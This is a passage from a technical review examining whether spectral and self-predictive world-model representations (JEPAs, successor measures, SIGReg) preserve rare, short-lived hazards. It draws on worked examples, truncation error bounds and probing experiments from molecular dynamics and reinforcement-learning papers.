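An eigenvector is a scaled copy of itself one step later, so a hazard that ends within a step ranks low. Singular vectors are less restrictive because they come in pairs, with one pattern for the present and another for the next step. With the normalisation Cui and colleagues use, the singular value is the correlation between the two patterns. A brief hazard can therefore be part of a highly correlated pair if it has a distinctive precursor.

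Suppose a ball rolls into the road in 0.1 per cent of frames, and a child is in the road in 0.1 per cent of frames. When the ball appears, the child follows in the next frame 90 per cent of the time. The correlation between the ball now and the child next is then (0.9 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001), or about 0.90, so the largest non-constant singular value is at least that large.

By contrast, suppose boulders fall without warning anywhere along a cliff road, where the car spends a tenth of its time (r = 0.1), and one lands in the road in 0.1 per cent of all frames (ε = 0.001). The correlation between being on the cliff road now and meeting a boulder in the next frame is √(ε(1 − r)/(r(1 − ε))), or about 0.095. No other feature of the current state predicts the boulder better, because the risk is the same all along the cliff road.

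By the same averaging argument, applied to squared singular values, at least 75 per cent of the child's indicator lies in singular vectors with singular values of 0.5 or more, compared with at most 4 per cent of the boulder's.

For rare events, the correlation is roughly the geometric mean of the probability that a precursor is followed by the hazard and the probability that a hazard was preceded by the precursor. Both are 0.9 for the child, while for the boulder they are 0.01 and 1. The hazard's share of the visits cancels out, much as it did for persistence.

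Ranking by eigenvalue and ranking by singular value can give very different results, as a three-state version of the ball example shows. From an empty road, a ball appears with probability 0.001 and a child without a ball with probability 0.0001. After a ball, the child appears with probability 0.9, and otherwise the road is empty again. After a child, the road is always empty. Apart from the eigenvalue of 1 for the constant pattern, the eigenvalues have a magnitude of only 0.03, while the largest non-constant singular value is at least 0.90. A method that ranks eigenvectors would drop both ball and child, and one that ranks singular vectors would keep them. In a reversible environment the two rankings agree, because the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. The rankings differ for one-way sequences, which is what accidents usually are.

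Most self-predictive models fall between the two, because they use a single encoder for the present and the next step. If the k latents are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the best linear predictor's error is k minus the sum of squared correlations between every present feature and every next feature. To use the link between ball and child, the encoder needs one dimension for each. Together they add about 0.81 to that sum, as much as two patterns with eigenvalues of 0.64. The child can therefore stay in the representation only if using those two dimensions for something else would not reduce the error more.

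### Slow modes in molecular dynamics

Chemists use leading eigenvectors to find rare events. A molecular simulation advances in steps of about a femtosecond, while a protein may take microseconds to fold. The simulated molecule therefore spends nearly all its time in one long-lived shape or another and rarely switches between them. Bonati, Piccini and Parrinello (2021), in *Deep Learning the Slow Modes for Rare Events Sampling*, look for the leading eigenvectors because these describe the switches.

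Bonati and colleagues train a neural network on distances between atoms or other structural measurements to maximise the sum of the squared leading eigenvalues. Tang and colleagues' self-predictive encoders maximise the same quantity when their features are eigenvectors. Bonati and colleagues then add an artificial force along the slowest learned pattern and check whether the molecule switches more often.

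Alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with two stable shapes, switched between them about two hundred times as often as in the first simulation. The method also worked when it started from a deliberately poor guess at the relevant motion, which had produced only a handful of switches in five microseconds. In chignolin, a very small protein, folding events became 20 times as frequent.

Their simulation of silicon crystallising is closer to the problem of giving warning. They compared the slowest eigenvector with a classifier trained to tell solid from liquid. Over almost the whole range of the classifier's output, the silicon was either completely crystalline or completely liquid, so the output gave little information about the stages in between. The eigenvector rose steadily with the number of crystalline atoms, so it also tracked how far crystallisation had gone.

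This supports the persistence result, but for a favourable kind of rare event, in which the switches are rare but the states on either side last a long time. Bonati and colleagues also needed some switches to learn from, and obtained them by simulating a range of temperatures or by pushing the molecule along a guessed direction. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because finding good variables requires observing switches, which itself requires good variables. Deliberately producing car crashes to learn from would be too dangerous outside a simulator.

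*Molecular Latent Space Simulators*, by Sidky, Chen and Ferguson (2020), reports a worse result for a brief state. They trained a three-dimensional latent on a 208-microsecond simulation of Trp-cage, another small protein, which folded or unfolded only 12 times. A model running entirely in that latent reproduced the slowest time scale well, at 2.89 microseconds against 3.00 in the original. But it missed one small, short-lived state, which the protein had entered when one of its building blocks flipped. The flip occurred only twice in the simulation, and they report that the three dimensions did not contain it.

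The persistence formula predicts that a three-dimensional latent would lose a state like this. The patterns it kept have eigenvalues from about 0.99 (slowest) to about 0.96 (fastest) per 20-nanosecond step, and a short-lived state would have a lower one. But two flips are very little data, so we can't separate the effect of the state's short duration from the effect of having so little data.

### Where rarity matters after all

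The results so far assume exactly known transition probabilities and features that can take any value. Neither assumption holds in practice, and rarity matters again when either one fails.

For a given share of the visits, the hazards with the largest eigenvalues are also the ones that a short recording is most likely to miss entirely. A hazard with ε = 0.001 and s = 0.99 lasts 100 steps on average, so the agent enters it only about once in 100,000 steps, and a recording of 10,000 steps has roughly a one in ten chance of containing it. A hazard with the same share and s = 0.05 would appear nine or ten times in that recording. Even when a recording does include a persistent hazard, a single visit gives only a crude estimate of its persistence.

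Another obstacle is the large value the feature must take inside the hazard. With ε = 0.001, the normalised indicator is about −0.03 on ordinary states and 1/√ε ≈ 31.6 inside the hazard. With ε equal to one in a million, the value inside the hazard is about 1,000. A network must learn these large values from very few frames while keeping its output almost constant on all the others.

Some networks can't produce such a spike. If each output lies between −1 and 1, a feature that only separates the hazard from everything else has a variance of at most 4ε(1 − ε), or 0.004, far short of 1. Bonati and colleagues avoid this limit by rescaling the outputs according to their covariance after the network computes them.

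Cui and colleagues' theory assumes latents of unit length, which have a similar limit. If 192 dimensions share the variance equally, no coordinate can be more than √192, or about 14, standard deviations from zero. A hazard must then account for at least about 0.5 per cent of visits to have a dimension to itself.

Limited evidence suggests that the form of a network's output affects whether training recovers the leading eigenvectors. Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks with a softmax output, which turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and 100 without one. The networks with softmax recovered the leading eigenvectors in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 70 per cent for those without it. They tested only alanine dipeptide and did not vary how rare its states were.

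Gaussian regularisers are a more serious problem, because a feature with a spike at 31.6 is very far from Gaussian. According to *CARE-WM* (2026), SIGReg responds to the wrong shape of distribution as well as to the wrong scale or unused dimensions. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) adopts SIGReg partly to control the tails, since Gaussian tails help keep learning stable when the data keeps changing.

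An exactly Gaussian latent limits how strongly any linear readout can correlate with a rare hazard. If the latents are standard Gaussian, so is any weighted sum of them with unit variance. Such a sum correlates most strongly with a hazard of ε = 0.001 when the hazard occupies the sum's top 0.1 per cent of values, which start at 3.09 standard deviations and average 3.37. Even then, the correlation with the hazard's indicator is only about 0.11, however many dimensions the latent has.

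A nonlinear readout could still detect the hazard by checking whether the sum exceeds 3.09, if noise did not blur the tail. But training does little to produce this arrangement of the latents. The hazard supplies only about 1 per cent of that direction's variance, so its persistence hardly affects the loss. Without the Gaussian constraint, a dedicated feature would get nearly all its variance from the hazard.

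In practice, SIGReg training penalises single extreme points less. The formula in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) averages a wave-like function of the projected latents over the batch and compares the result with the value for a Gaussian. One frame in a batch of 256 can move that average by at most 2/256, however far out its latent lies, so the penalty barely discourages one extreme latent. It does discourage a dimension that is almost constant on all the other frames, as a normalised hazard indicator would be. In more than three batches out of four, that dimension would be indistinguishable from a collapsed one, so the hazard has to share its dimensions with ordinary variables.

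### A guarantee for Gaussian worlds

Sharing would be harmless if the encoder recovered every variable that matters, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves that under some conditions it does. The theorem assumes N independent hidden variables, such as positions and angles, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. At each step, a variable z becomes ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the same for every variable. An unknown nonlinear process turns the variables into images. The encoder outputs N numbers that must also be standard Gaussian, and training minimises the squared distance between its outputs at successive steps. The minimum is 2(1 − ρ)N, and the only encoders that reach it return the true variables up to a rotation or reflection.

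The proof ranks the eigenvectors, which in this world are the Hermite polynomials. They split any function of the variables into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, with eigenvalues ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. Any nonlinear part makes successive latents less similar, so the best encoder is linear. The Gaussian constraint then forces it to be a rotation or reflection.

Some rare hazards can still be detected from the hidden variables that the encoder recovers. Suppose a robot's tilt is one of these variables and the robot topples once its tilt exceeds 3.09 standard deviations. Toppling is rare, but it corresponds to extreme values of a variable the encoder already recovers, so a threshold on the recovered tilt would detect it.

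The paper also proves a converse: among worlds with independent variables, stationary distributions and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee a linear encoder. In the others, each variable's slowest pattern still either always rises or always falls as the variable increases, which preserves the order of its values but distorts the distances between them. A yes-or-no variable that tends to persist, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road, falls outside even this wider class, because its next value can't be a function of the present one plus independent noise.

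The result also depends on all variables changing at the same speed. If a slow variable has ρ = 0.99, its first five Hermite polynomials have eigenvalues of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.961 and 0.951. All five rank above a faster variable with ρ = 0.95. In experiments with unequal speeds, the encoder recovered a quadratic function of the slow variable instead of the fast variable. Bittracher and colleagues describe the same redundancy in molecular systems, where several leading eigenvectors can be functions of one another. A variable that signals a brief hazard is likely to be fast, so functions of slower variables could take its place.

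When the latent has fewer dimensions than the world has variables, the encoder tends to drop some variables instead of encoding all of them less precisely. A linear readout from a four-dimensional latent recovered about half of the total variance of eight equally fast variables. Which variables the encoder keeps in this case is an open question.

An approximate version of the theorem covers imperfect training. If the latents are uncorrelated with unit variance, the mean squared recovery error is at most D + D², where D is the excess training loss divided by 2ρ(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99, an excess loss of 0.001 permits an error of about 0.05. Because this error is an average over all states, it could be about 50 on the rarest 0.1 per cent if the others were recovered almost perfectly.

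*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) also undoes the rotation, so that each latent dimension corresponds to one hidden variable. This would help a monitor that tracks a single variable. For JEPAs, though, the method builds on the original theorem's guarantee, so it also assumes a Gaussian world.

That assumption mattered in simulations with less ideal data, where distributions ranged from heavy-tailed to flat. Recovery was best for Gaussian variables. Of the variables tested, heavy-tailed ones are the most like a rare hazard because they occasionally take extreme values. SIGReg performed better on them than VICReg, an older penalty that constrains only variances and correlations, so a stricter Gaussian constraint is not always worse for unusual states.

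The most realistic test used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian process with ρ = 0.99, a linear readout of the latents explained 95 per cent of their variance. The encoder was then trained on pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm. With successive frames, the readout explained 71 per cent of the variance in the slower joint's angle and none in the faster joint's, even though the faster joint's angle had a correlation of 0.999 from one frame to the next. With frames eight steps apart, it explained about 80 per cent for both joints. The policy's data violated several assumptions at once, including the Gaussian distribution and equal speeds, so the experiment does not show which violation caused the encoder to miss the faster joint's angle.

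## How large is the value error when a costly state is left out?

When a representation merges a pit with the room around it, the agent misjudges the value of being in the pit and may then misjudge the action that leads there. The usual measures of error can make this mistake look small because they average over visits, which gives rare states very little weight.

### What truncation removes

In the two-room example, the value function was a sum over eigenvectors uᵢ, each weighted by αᵢ/(1 − γλᵢ). If moves are reversible and each uᵢ has a mean square of 1 over the agent's visits, αᵢ is ⟨r, uᵢ⟩, the average over visits of reward times pattern. So

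V = Σ [⟨r, uᵢ⟩ / (1 − γλᵢ)] uᵢ.

Keeping only the first k patterns removes every term after the kth. Because the patterns are orthogonal, the squared error, averaged over visits, is the sum of (αᵢ/(1 − γλᵢ))² over the dropped patterns.

In the two-room building, keeping only two patterns made the forecasts of visits to the pit about right when starting from the rooms but far too low when starting from the pit. If each step in the pit gives a reward of −100 and γ = 0.99, this truncation changes the pit's value from −210.8 to −13.6, an error of 197. The root-mean-square error, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, is only about 6 because the agent spends 99.9 per cent of its time in the rooms.

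### A penalty of 1,000 with an average size of 10

The rule in the two-room example selects patterns without using the reward. Using the reward doesn't solve the problem if the designer still judges patterns by average error.

Suppose a hazard carries a penalty of 1,000 and the agent visits it once in 10,000 steps. The penalty's root-mean-square size is 1,000 × √0.0001 = 10. Suppose an everyday reward pattern is +20 in one half of the building and −20 in the other, so its root-mean-square size is 20. If the representation can hold only one of them, keeping the everyday pattern gives a lower average error.

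The table shows the error from dropping the hazard or the everyday pattern. The value columns use γ = 0.99 and the eigenvalues from the two-room building, which are 0.5 for the hazard and 0.98 for the everyday pattern.

| Dropped | Average reward error | Largest reward error | Average value error | Largest value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard penalty | 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,980 |
| Everyday pattern | 20 | 20 | 671 | 671 |

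If the goal is to minimize average reward error, the model should keep the costly state over the everyday pattern only when the penalty exceeds 2,000. For average value error, the penalty would have to exceed about 34,000, because the everyday pattern lasts longer and discounting multiplies it by 34 but the penalty by only 2. Minimizing the largest error instead would favor keeping the costly state in both cases.

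An agent chooses by comparing the values of actions in a single state, so the average error over states is a poor measure of how well it chooses. If every estimate is within e of the true value, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best action. If only the root-mean-square error is e, the error at a state that receives a fraction ε of the visits can be as large as e/√ε, which is 100e for the hazard above. Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025), in *Shift Before You Learn*, therefore ask for entry-by-entry accuracy before an agent acts greedily on its estimates.

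A safety claim requires the same kind of accuracy, though perhaps not in every state. An agent already in the pit may have no useful choice left, and then a wrong value there does no further harm. The most important estimates are for the actions at the edge of the pit.

### The worst reward and the worst state

A guarantee can cover the worst possible reward and still average over states. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, provide one for the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. They split the advantage into an immediate part, which they calculate exactly from the current reward, and a delayed part, which they compress. The compression pairs patterns fᵢ over present states and actions with patterns gᵢ over future ones, and each pair has a singular value σᵢ. If the model keeps k pairs, the mean squared error for a reward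 r is

(γ/(1 − γ))² × Σ σᵢ²⟨gᵢ, r⟩², summed over the dropped pairs.

Keeping the pairs with the largest singular values minimizes both the average error over randomly drawn rewards and the worst-case error over all rewards with a mean square of at most 1. The formula implies that the first dropped pattern, gₖ₊₁, is a reward that attains this worst case. With γ = 0.99 and σₖ₊₁ = 0.1, a reward of average size 1 with that shape produces an average error of 9.9.

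The guarantee is weak for the hazard with a penalty of 1,000. The penalty has an average size of 10, so the average error could be 99. That average allows an error of 9,900 at a state-action pair that receives one visit in 10,000.

The formula is more useful when the designer knows the penalty, because it then gives the average loss for that penalty. Tang, Miao and colleagues work through such a case in Taxi, a small simulated world where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Delivery earns a reward in only 4 of 2,400 state-action pairs, which account for about one in 68,000 discounted visits under the original policy. The first 64 of the 399 patterns held 0.88 per cent of the squared size of the reward's delayed effect, and 66 per cent lay beyond the 256th. Even with exact patterns, making one greedy improvement to the policy gained the agent almost nothing when it used up to 280 of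 them. The agent reached the best possible policy only with all 399.

The algebra is the same for a penalty as for a reward, but avoiding a hazard probably requires fewer patterns than making a delivery does in Taxi. A delivery takes a long sequence of correct actions, while avoiding a hazard may take only one.

The same paper tested eight learned representations on two Taxi tasks with safety-related names. On "safe delivery", SUAF recovered 45 per cent of the possible improvement over the original policy. A forward-backward model scored −90 per cent, meaning it made the policy much worse. On "center hazard", no method recovered more than 0.5 per cent. Errors in learning the patterns also affect these scores, so truncation may not be the main cause of the low ones.

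### Why successor models have an error floor

Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) write in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* that the best r-dimensional approximation of the successor measure tends to erase "high frequencies" in the reward and value function, which smooths them and favours long-range behaviour. They consider this acceptable unless the reward changes quickly from state to state, as on a checkerboard.

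Their remedy is to add a second value estimate, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to correct the compressed model's errors for a particular reward. This could restore a hazard's penalty, but only after the penalty has appeared in the training data.

Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* that, however well a forward-backward model with d dimensions trains, the error in its successor matrix is at least σ_d₊₁, the first dropped singular value. They measure this error by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector.

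This floor applies to the matrix, and the value error for a particular reward can be much smaller. A reward with nothing in the dropped directions loses nothing. In the other direction, Azad and colleagues prove that the largest value error is at most

2√n × ‖r‖ × (training error + σ_d₊₁) / (1 − γ),

where n is the number of state-action pairs and ‖r‖ is the largest reward in absolute size.

A result from Dubail and colleagues implies that this bound is too loose to certify anything about an ordinary successor measure. The series for the successor measure starts with the identity matrix, which records the agent's present state. No low-rank matrix approximates the identity well, because every state needs its own entry, so every singular value of the successor measure is at least 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.5.

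If the agent visits all n state-action pairs equally often, the two papers' norms agree, and the error bound is at least √n × ‖r‖/(1 − γ) for any d below n. No true value can exceed ‖r‖/(1 − γ), so with 10,000 pairs the bound is at least 100 times the largest possible value.

### Skipping the first few steps

Dubail and colleagues make the successor matrix easier to compress by counting visits only from step k onwards. Short-lived patterns fade during the skipped steps, so a few dimensions can describe what remains of this k-shifted successor measure, Pᵏ(I − γP)⁻¹. For example, an agent in a four-room building might rarely change rooms, while its position within a room soon stops depending on where in that room it started. A modest shift then makes Pᵏ almost equal to a rank-four matrix that records little more than which room the agent is in.

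The value error from a nearby hazard depends on how long the hazard lasts. Suppose an action drops the agent into the pit, where it has a 50% chance of staying at each step. Its expected presence there is 1 at the first step, then 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. A shift of three leaves out the first two steps, which make up three quarters of that total (ignoring discounting and later falls). If the hazard always ends after one step, the shift leaves it out entirely. If a wreck stays on the road for good, the shift leaves out only two steps of an effective horizon of 100.

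In return, the method guarantees that if the model keeps r patterns, the truncation error in each entry is at most √(σᵣ₊₁ξ). Here ξ is the largest value of Σ σᵢψᵢ(x)² over all states x, and ψᵢ(x) is the entry for x in the ith left singular vector. For a state with a share ε of the weight, the squares ψᵢ(x)² add up to 1/ε, which is 10,000 for the hazard in the penalty example. A rare state can therefore make the guarantee much weaker, unless the patterns concentrated on it have very small singular values.

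Estimating the matrix from data adds more error. For a given accuracy, the theorem requires more observations of each state-action pair as the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows. If the weights range from 0.0001 to 0.5, the ratio is 5,000. Giving every pair equal weight reduces the ratio to 1, but another factor then grows with the mismatch between the weights and the agent's long-run visits. Dubail and colleagues note that the result applies mainly when the weights are fairly even, which excludes many of the environments where rare hazards are a concern.

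The researchers tested the method in a maze of 104 states. With an exact successor measure, shifting helped a compressed model reach its goals, especially when stopping within two steps of the goal counted as a success. When they learned the measure from data, a shift of three worked best and larger shifts did worse. Shifting removes local information, and they expect that adding separate estimates of local transitions would help on other tasks.

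Azad and colleagues obtain similar smoothing by making the agent repeat each action several times. In a continuous four-room maze, repeating actions improved performance, while increasing the model from 25 to 400 dimensions without repetition did not. But an agent that repeats an action ten times sees none of the observations in between and cannot react until the ten steps are over. Azad and colleagues warn that the approach may work less well for tasks that require near-instantaneous reactions, and braking for a child in the road is such a task.

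SUAF's exact immediate term can restore some of the missing local information. Tang, Miao and colleagues retrained a forward-backward model to predict only delayed effects and supplied the immediate term separately. On a reward that depended on both the action and the state, the model's score rose from 0.06 to 0.55 in a grid world and from 0.11 to 0.40 in a four-room maze, where the best possible policy scores 1.

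Whether this helps with a hazard depends on where the designer attaches the penalty. If the penalty is for stepping over the edge, the immediate term includes all of it, regardless of the number of patterns. If the penalty is for being in the pit, the immediate term is zero because every action taken there receives the same penalty. The harm from stepping in then counts as a delayed effect, which truncation can remove.

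### Approximating the reward with k eigenvectors

Chandrasekar and Machado truncate the reward itself and then ask how far the optimal values can move. Their bound on the largest error over all states is

‖r‖_G / ((1 − γ)√μₖ₊₁),

where ‖r‖_G is the reward's graph total variation and μₖ₊₁ is the first dropped eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. A gentle reward or a large basis makes the bound smaller. It also covers every state separately, as a safety claim requires.

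The proof has a gap when visits are uneven. It bounds the largest reward error using an unweighted sum of squares, but the eigenvectors are orthogonal only when states are weighted by how often they are visited. In the two-room building with k = 2 and a penalty of 1,000 in the pit, this step gives a bound of about 707 on the reward error, but the actual error in the pit is about 998. With visit weighting throughout, the average error is about 32, and dividing by √0.001 to cover the pit gives a bound of about 1,000. The final bound on values still holds in this example because the factor of 1/(1 − γ) makes it loose enough. It also held in the paper's test in a four-room maze, where a random walk visits the states about equally often.

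Adding eigenvectors does not reliably help in practice. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method scored best with one eigenvector, because adding more made training harder.

Chandrasekar and Machado's Laplacian Keyboard works around the limit by switching between policies. Pre-training produces a library of policies, each optimal for some weighted sum of the eigenvectors. A second policy, trained on the actual task, chooses from this library every few steps. In the four-room maze, the policy for a reward reconstructed from five eigenvectors never reached the goal, but a sequence of three policies took a nearly optimal route. On a simulated two-legged walker, switching between two policies more than doubled the score on all four tasks.

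The second policy sees the full state, so it could learn to steer round a pit that the eigenvectors omit, but only from the penalty, during up to 200,000 steps of practice on the task. In the walker experiments it also chose a behaviour only once every five steps, so it could not respond to a hazard one step away until the current behaviour ended. Those tasks had no hazards and no early endings, so they do not show how often this would matter.

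### Recognising the approach to a hazard

An agent needs to recognise that it is getting close to a pit, but it doesn't need a detailed picture of the bottom. The chance of reaching a hazard can vary smoothly even when the hazard is a single point, which is why the crash probability in the driving example had an eigenvalue of 1.

A low-rank model can predict visits to a hazard well even if it represents the hazard itself poorly. An example is the random walk round a ring that Blier and colleagues use to justify low-rank models. When γ is close to 1, the eigenvalues of the walk's successor measure fall roughly as 1/j², where j is the number of waves that fit round the ring in the matching eigenvector. Suppose the ring has 100 states, one of them a hazard, and γ = 0.99. The hazard's indicator, which is 1 at the hazard and 0 elsewhere, contains every eigenvector equally, so the 11 smoothest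 hold only 11 per cent of its squared size. The same 11 eigenvectors hold 97 per cent of the squared size of the expected discounted number of visits to the hazard.

| Steps from the hazard | Expected visits, exact | With 11 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.09 | 5.35 |
| 1 | 6.15 | 5.29 |
| 2 | 5.34 | 5.13 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 4.08 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.74 |

The compressed model forecasts the danger almost perfectly from ten steps away, and its forecast rises all the way to the hazard. An agent could use this forecast to stay away from the hazard.

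The compressed model does much worse at the last step, when the agent is next to the hazard and can step in or step back. The exact difference in expected visits between the two actions is 1.75, but the model estimates 0.22. With a penalty of 1,000 per visit, stepping in lowers the expected return by about 1,750 more than stepping back does, while the model's estimate is about 220. A bonus of 500 for stepping in would be enough to make the agent choose wrongly.

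The reply is also weaker in worlds with more dimensions. Blier and colleagues cite Weyl's law, a general result about diffusion. It implies that in d dimensions, the jth largest eigenvalue of the successor measure falls roughly as j^(−2/d). To reach eigenvalues ten times smaller, a model needs about three times as many patterns in one dimension and 1,000 times as many in six. For a hazard at a single point in four or more dimensions, any fixed number of patterns eventually accounts for less than half of the squared size as the grid becomes finer. Hazards that fill a larger region are easier to represent.

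The smoothness of the value function also depends on the policy. If a robot walks beside a canal and often stumbles, its chance of falling in rises gradually towards the water. If it almost never stumbles, the chance jumps from near zero everywhere on the path to near one a single step over the edge. The more skilled the policy that generates the training data, the more sharply the value can change where a wrong action would be fatal.

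## Which features do trained predictive world models drop?

The theory describes what an idealised encoder keeps. To find out what a trained encoder keeps, researchers freeze it and train a probe, a small network that tries to recover a known quantity, such as an object's position, from the latents. These experiments show that predictive world models can lose objects that are visible in every frame, usually because the encoder keeps something that changes more slowly instead.

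### A dot in front of a fixed background

In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) trained JEPAs on a million short videos of a dot moving around a square. The model received the dot's displacement at each step as the action, so the dot's next position was always predictable. They added random noise or a photograph behind the dot. This background changed every frame in some videos and stayed the same in others.

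A linear probe could recover the dot's position when the background kept changing but not when it stayed fixed, even after the researchers retuned the training settings for each kind and strength of background. A model trained to reconstruct the pixels kept the dot in both cases, as long as the background was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

This happens because a JEPA can reach a loss of zero by copying the background and ignoring the dot. The copied values never change within a video, so the predictor only has to repeat its input. These values differ between videos, which satisfies VICReg, the penalty against collapse. In spectral terms, each pixel of a fixed random background is a pattern with eigenvalue 1. The images had 784 pixels and the latent had 512 dimensions, so the background alone could fill the latent.

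This failure can also occur without a fixed background. In another test, Sobal and colleagues used three dots, each in its own colour channel: one that the actions moved, one that moved unpredictably and one that stayed still. On a square with sides of length 1, always guessing the centre gives an error of about 0.3. The JEPA trained with VICReg located the still dot to within 0.066, but its error for the controlled dot was 0.277, no better than the 0.235 of an untrained network. A model trained by reconstruction located the controlled dot to within 0.021. The still dot and the controlled dot were both predictable, but the JEPA kept only the slower one.

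These were toy images, but the researchers suggested that a driving model trained on dash-cam video might likewise learn cloud patterns instead of traffic behaviour.

### The ball, the cactus and the golf obstacles

SIGReg, the newer penalty that LeWorldModel uses, has the same weakness. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on three simple games. Pong has two bats, a ball and a scoreboard. In Dino, a dinosaur has to jump over cactuses, and in Golf, a ball has to get past moving obstacles. Each game's visible state can be described by at most eight numbers, so a 192-dimensional latent had plenty of room for it. The probes were deep networks, which can find information stored in a complicated form. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

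| Game | Feature | Untrained encoder | LeWorldModel | LeWorldModel, tuned | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Pong | Bats | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| Pong | Ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 0.005 |
| Dino | Sky colour | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Dino | Cactus | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.990 | 0.011 |
| Golf | Wood background | 0.653 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.033 |
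| Golf | Moving bars | 0.857 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 0.095 |
| Golf | Rotating cross | 0.296 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 0.083 |

LeWorldModel encoded the slowly changing score almost perfectly but lost information about the ball. An untrained encoder preserves most of that information, so training must have removed it. In Dino, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps and then climbed back to 1 by step 20,000, with no sign of this in the training loss.

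Tuning SIGReg's weight helped in Pong, where the best weight was about 1,000 times the default, but it made the cactus harder to recover. Karmann and colleagues chose the weight with the lowest average error over all features, so lower error on the clouds could outweigh higher error on the cactus.

The cactus and the golf obstacles are the closest things to hazards in these games. Hitting a cactus costs a life, and hitting an obstacle stops the game. LeWorldModel lost the golf obstacles, whereas Touati and Ollivier's Ms. Pacman agent had to encode the monsters because capture ended the game. One likely reason is that LeWorldModel had also lost the golf ball, with an error of 0.942. Without the ball's position, knowing where the obstacles are doesn't help to predict when the game will stop.

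MotionJEPA adds a second encoder, which compresses the difference between two consecutive frames. Another network must predict this code from the two frames' latents, so the latents must record whatever moved. This recovered every feature in the three games. It also improved planning in four control tasks where a wood texture, fixed within each run, replaced the plain background. On average, LeWorldModel's planner succeeded in 20 per cent of runs and MotionJEPA's in 82 per cent. MotionJEPA was still worse at forecasting a hazard than at detecting it. Its error for the cactus rose from 0.011 to 0.243 after five predicted steps.

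### One colour per episode

The backgrounds in *MotionJEPA* and the dot experiments were detailed, but Bui, Pippos and Dayoub (2026) found in *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* that a single colour can have a similar effect. They trained LeWorldModel on 10,000 simulated episodes of a robot arm handling objects such as a cube and a drawer. A linear probe could recover the positions of the cube and the arm's tip. They then chose a random colour for each episode, blended it half-and-half into every frame and trained the model again. After that, the probe could recover neither position.

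A colour is only three numbers, so it is surprising that it could displace other features from 192 dimensions. The redundancy of slow variables probably explains this, because it lets the encoder fill many dimensions with different functions of the same three numbers. But blending in a colour also halves the contrast of the scene, and the result comes from one training run and linear probes. A similar model trained on three-dimensional points kept both positions when the researchers changed only the points' colours.

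Losing fast features can even be useful. Bui and colleagues took models trained without the added colour and deliberately truncated the latent to its 42 slowest directions. In the point-based model, the probe's estimate of the cube's position still had a correlation of 0.948 with the truth, but the correlation for the arm's tip fell to 0.470. When the researchers used these slow directions to choose among a robot policy's candidate actions, the average success rate rose from 69.5 to 76.7 per cent. In this simulation almost nothing moves unless the arm moves it, so the slow features describe the task. The researchers warn that the same truncation may discard features that matter where other things move by themselves. Those could include the features that describe a pedestrian.

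Larger robot models show a related loss. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict a robot's actions and future camera images while also learning the latent. They compared designs on 245 hours of robot data, then scaled one up to 1.6 billion parameters and about 6,400 hours. The latents gradually lost information about motion during training, even though standard penalties prevented complete collapse and the latents still differed from scene to scene, and the robot's performance suffered.

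A still image doesn't show velocity, so an encoder that takes one frame at a time can't record it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frozen in a Frame* that JEPA world models encode frames this way. They add a separate code for motion, computed from differences between frames, which improved planning on a task that involves stopping at a goal. A child waiting at the kerb and a child about to run into the road can look alike in a single frame. A predictor that uses several past latents, as LeWorldModel's does, could tell them apart, but only if those latents record where the child is.

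### A random cue that decides the reward

The dot, the ball and the cube all move in regular ways. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a random cue that the agent needs to choose the right action. The images are 12 × 12 pixels, with a striped background that moves regularly and a 3 × 3 patch in one corner that has two possible states. In the main test, the patch's state is random at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns a reward only if its action matches the patch's state.

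Pendharkar separately varied whether the agent controls the patch and whether the patch determines the reward. Every method used the same encoder network and had three training runs. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe for the patch's state; chance accuracy is 0.50.

| Training objective | Controlled, decides reward | Controlled, irrelevant | Uncontrolled, irrelevant | Uncontrolled, decides reward |
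|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA that receives the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA that also predicts reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two more reward-free objectives, which also train the model to infer the agent's action, scored 0.52 on the uncontrolled cue when the agent acted at random. None of these latents had collapsed, since their effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions in use) was between 38 and 42. The latent was not too small either, since enlarging it from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised the JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. In a second simulated world, the plain JEPA again scored 0.51, but two of the objectives that use actions reached about 0.60, with large differences between runs.

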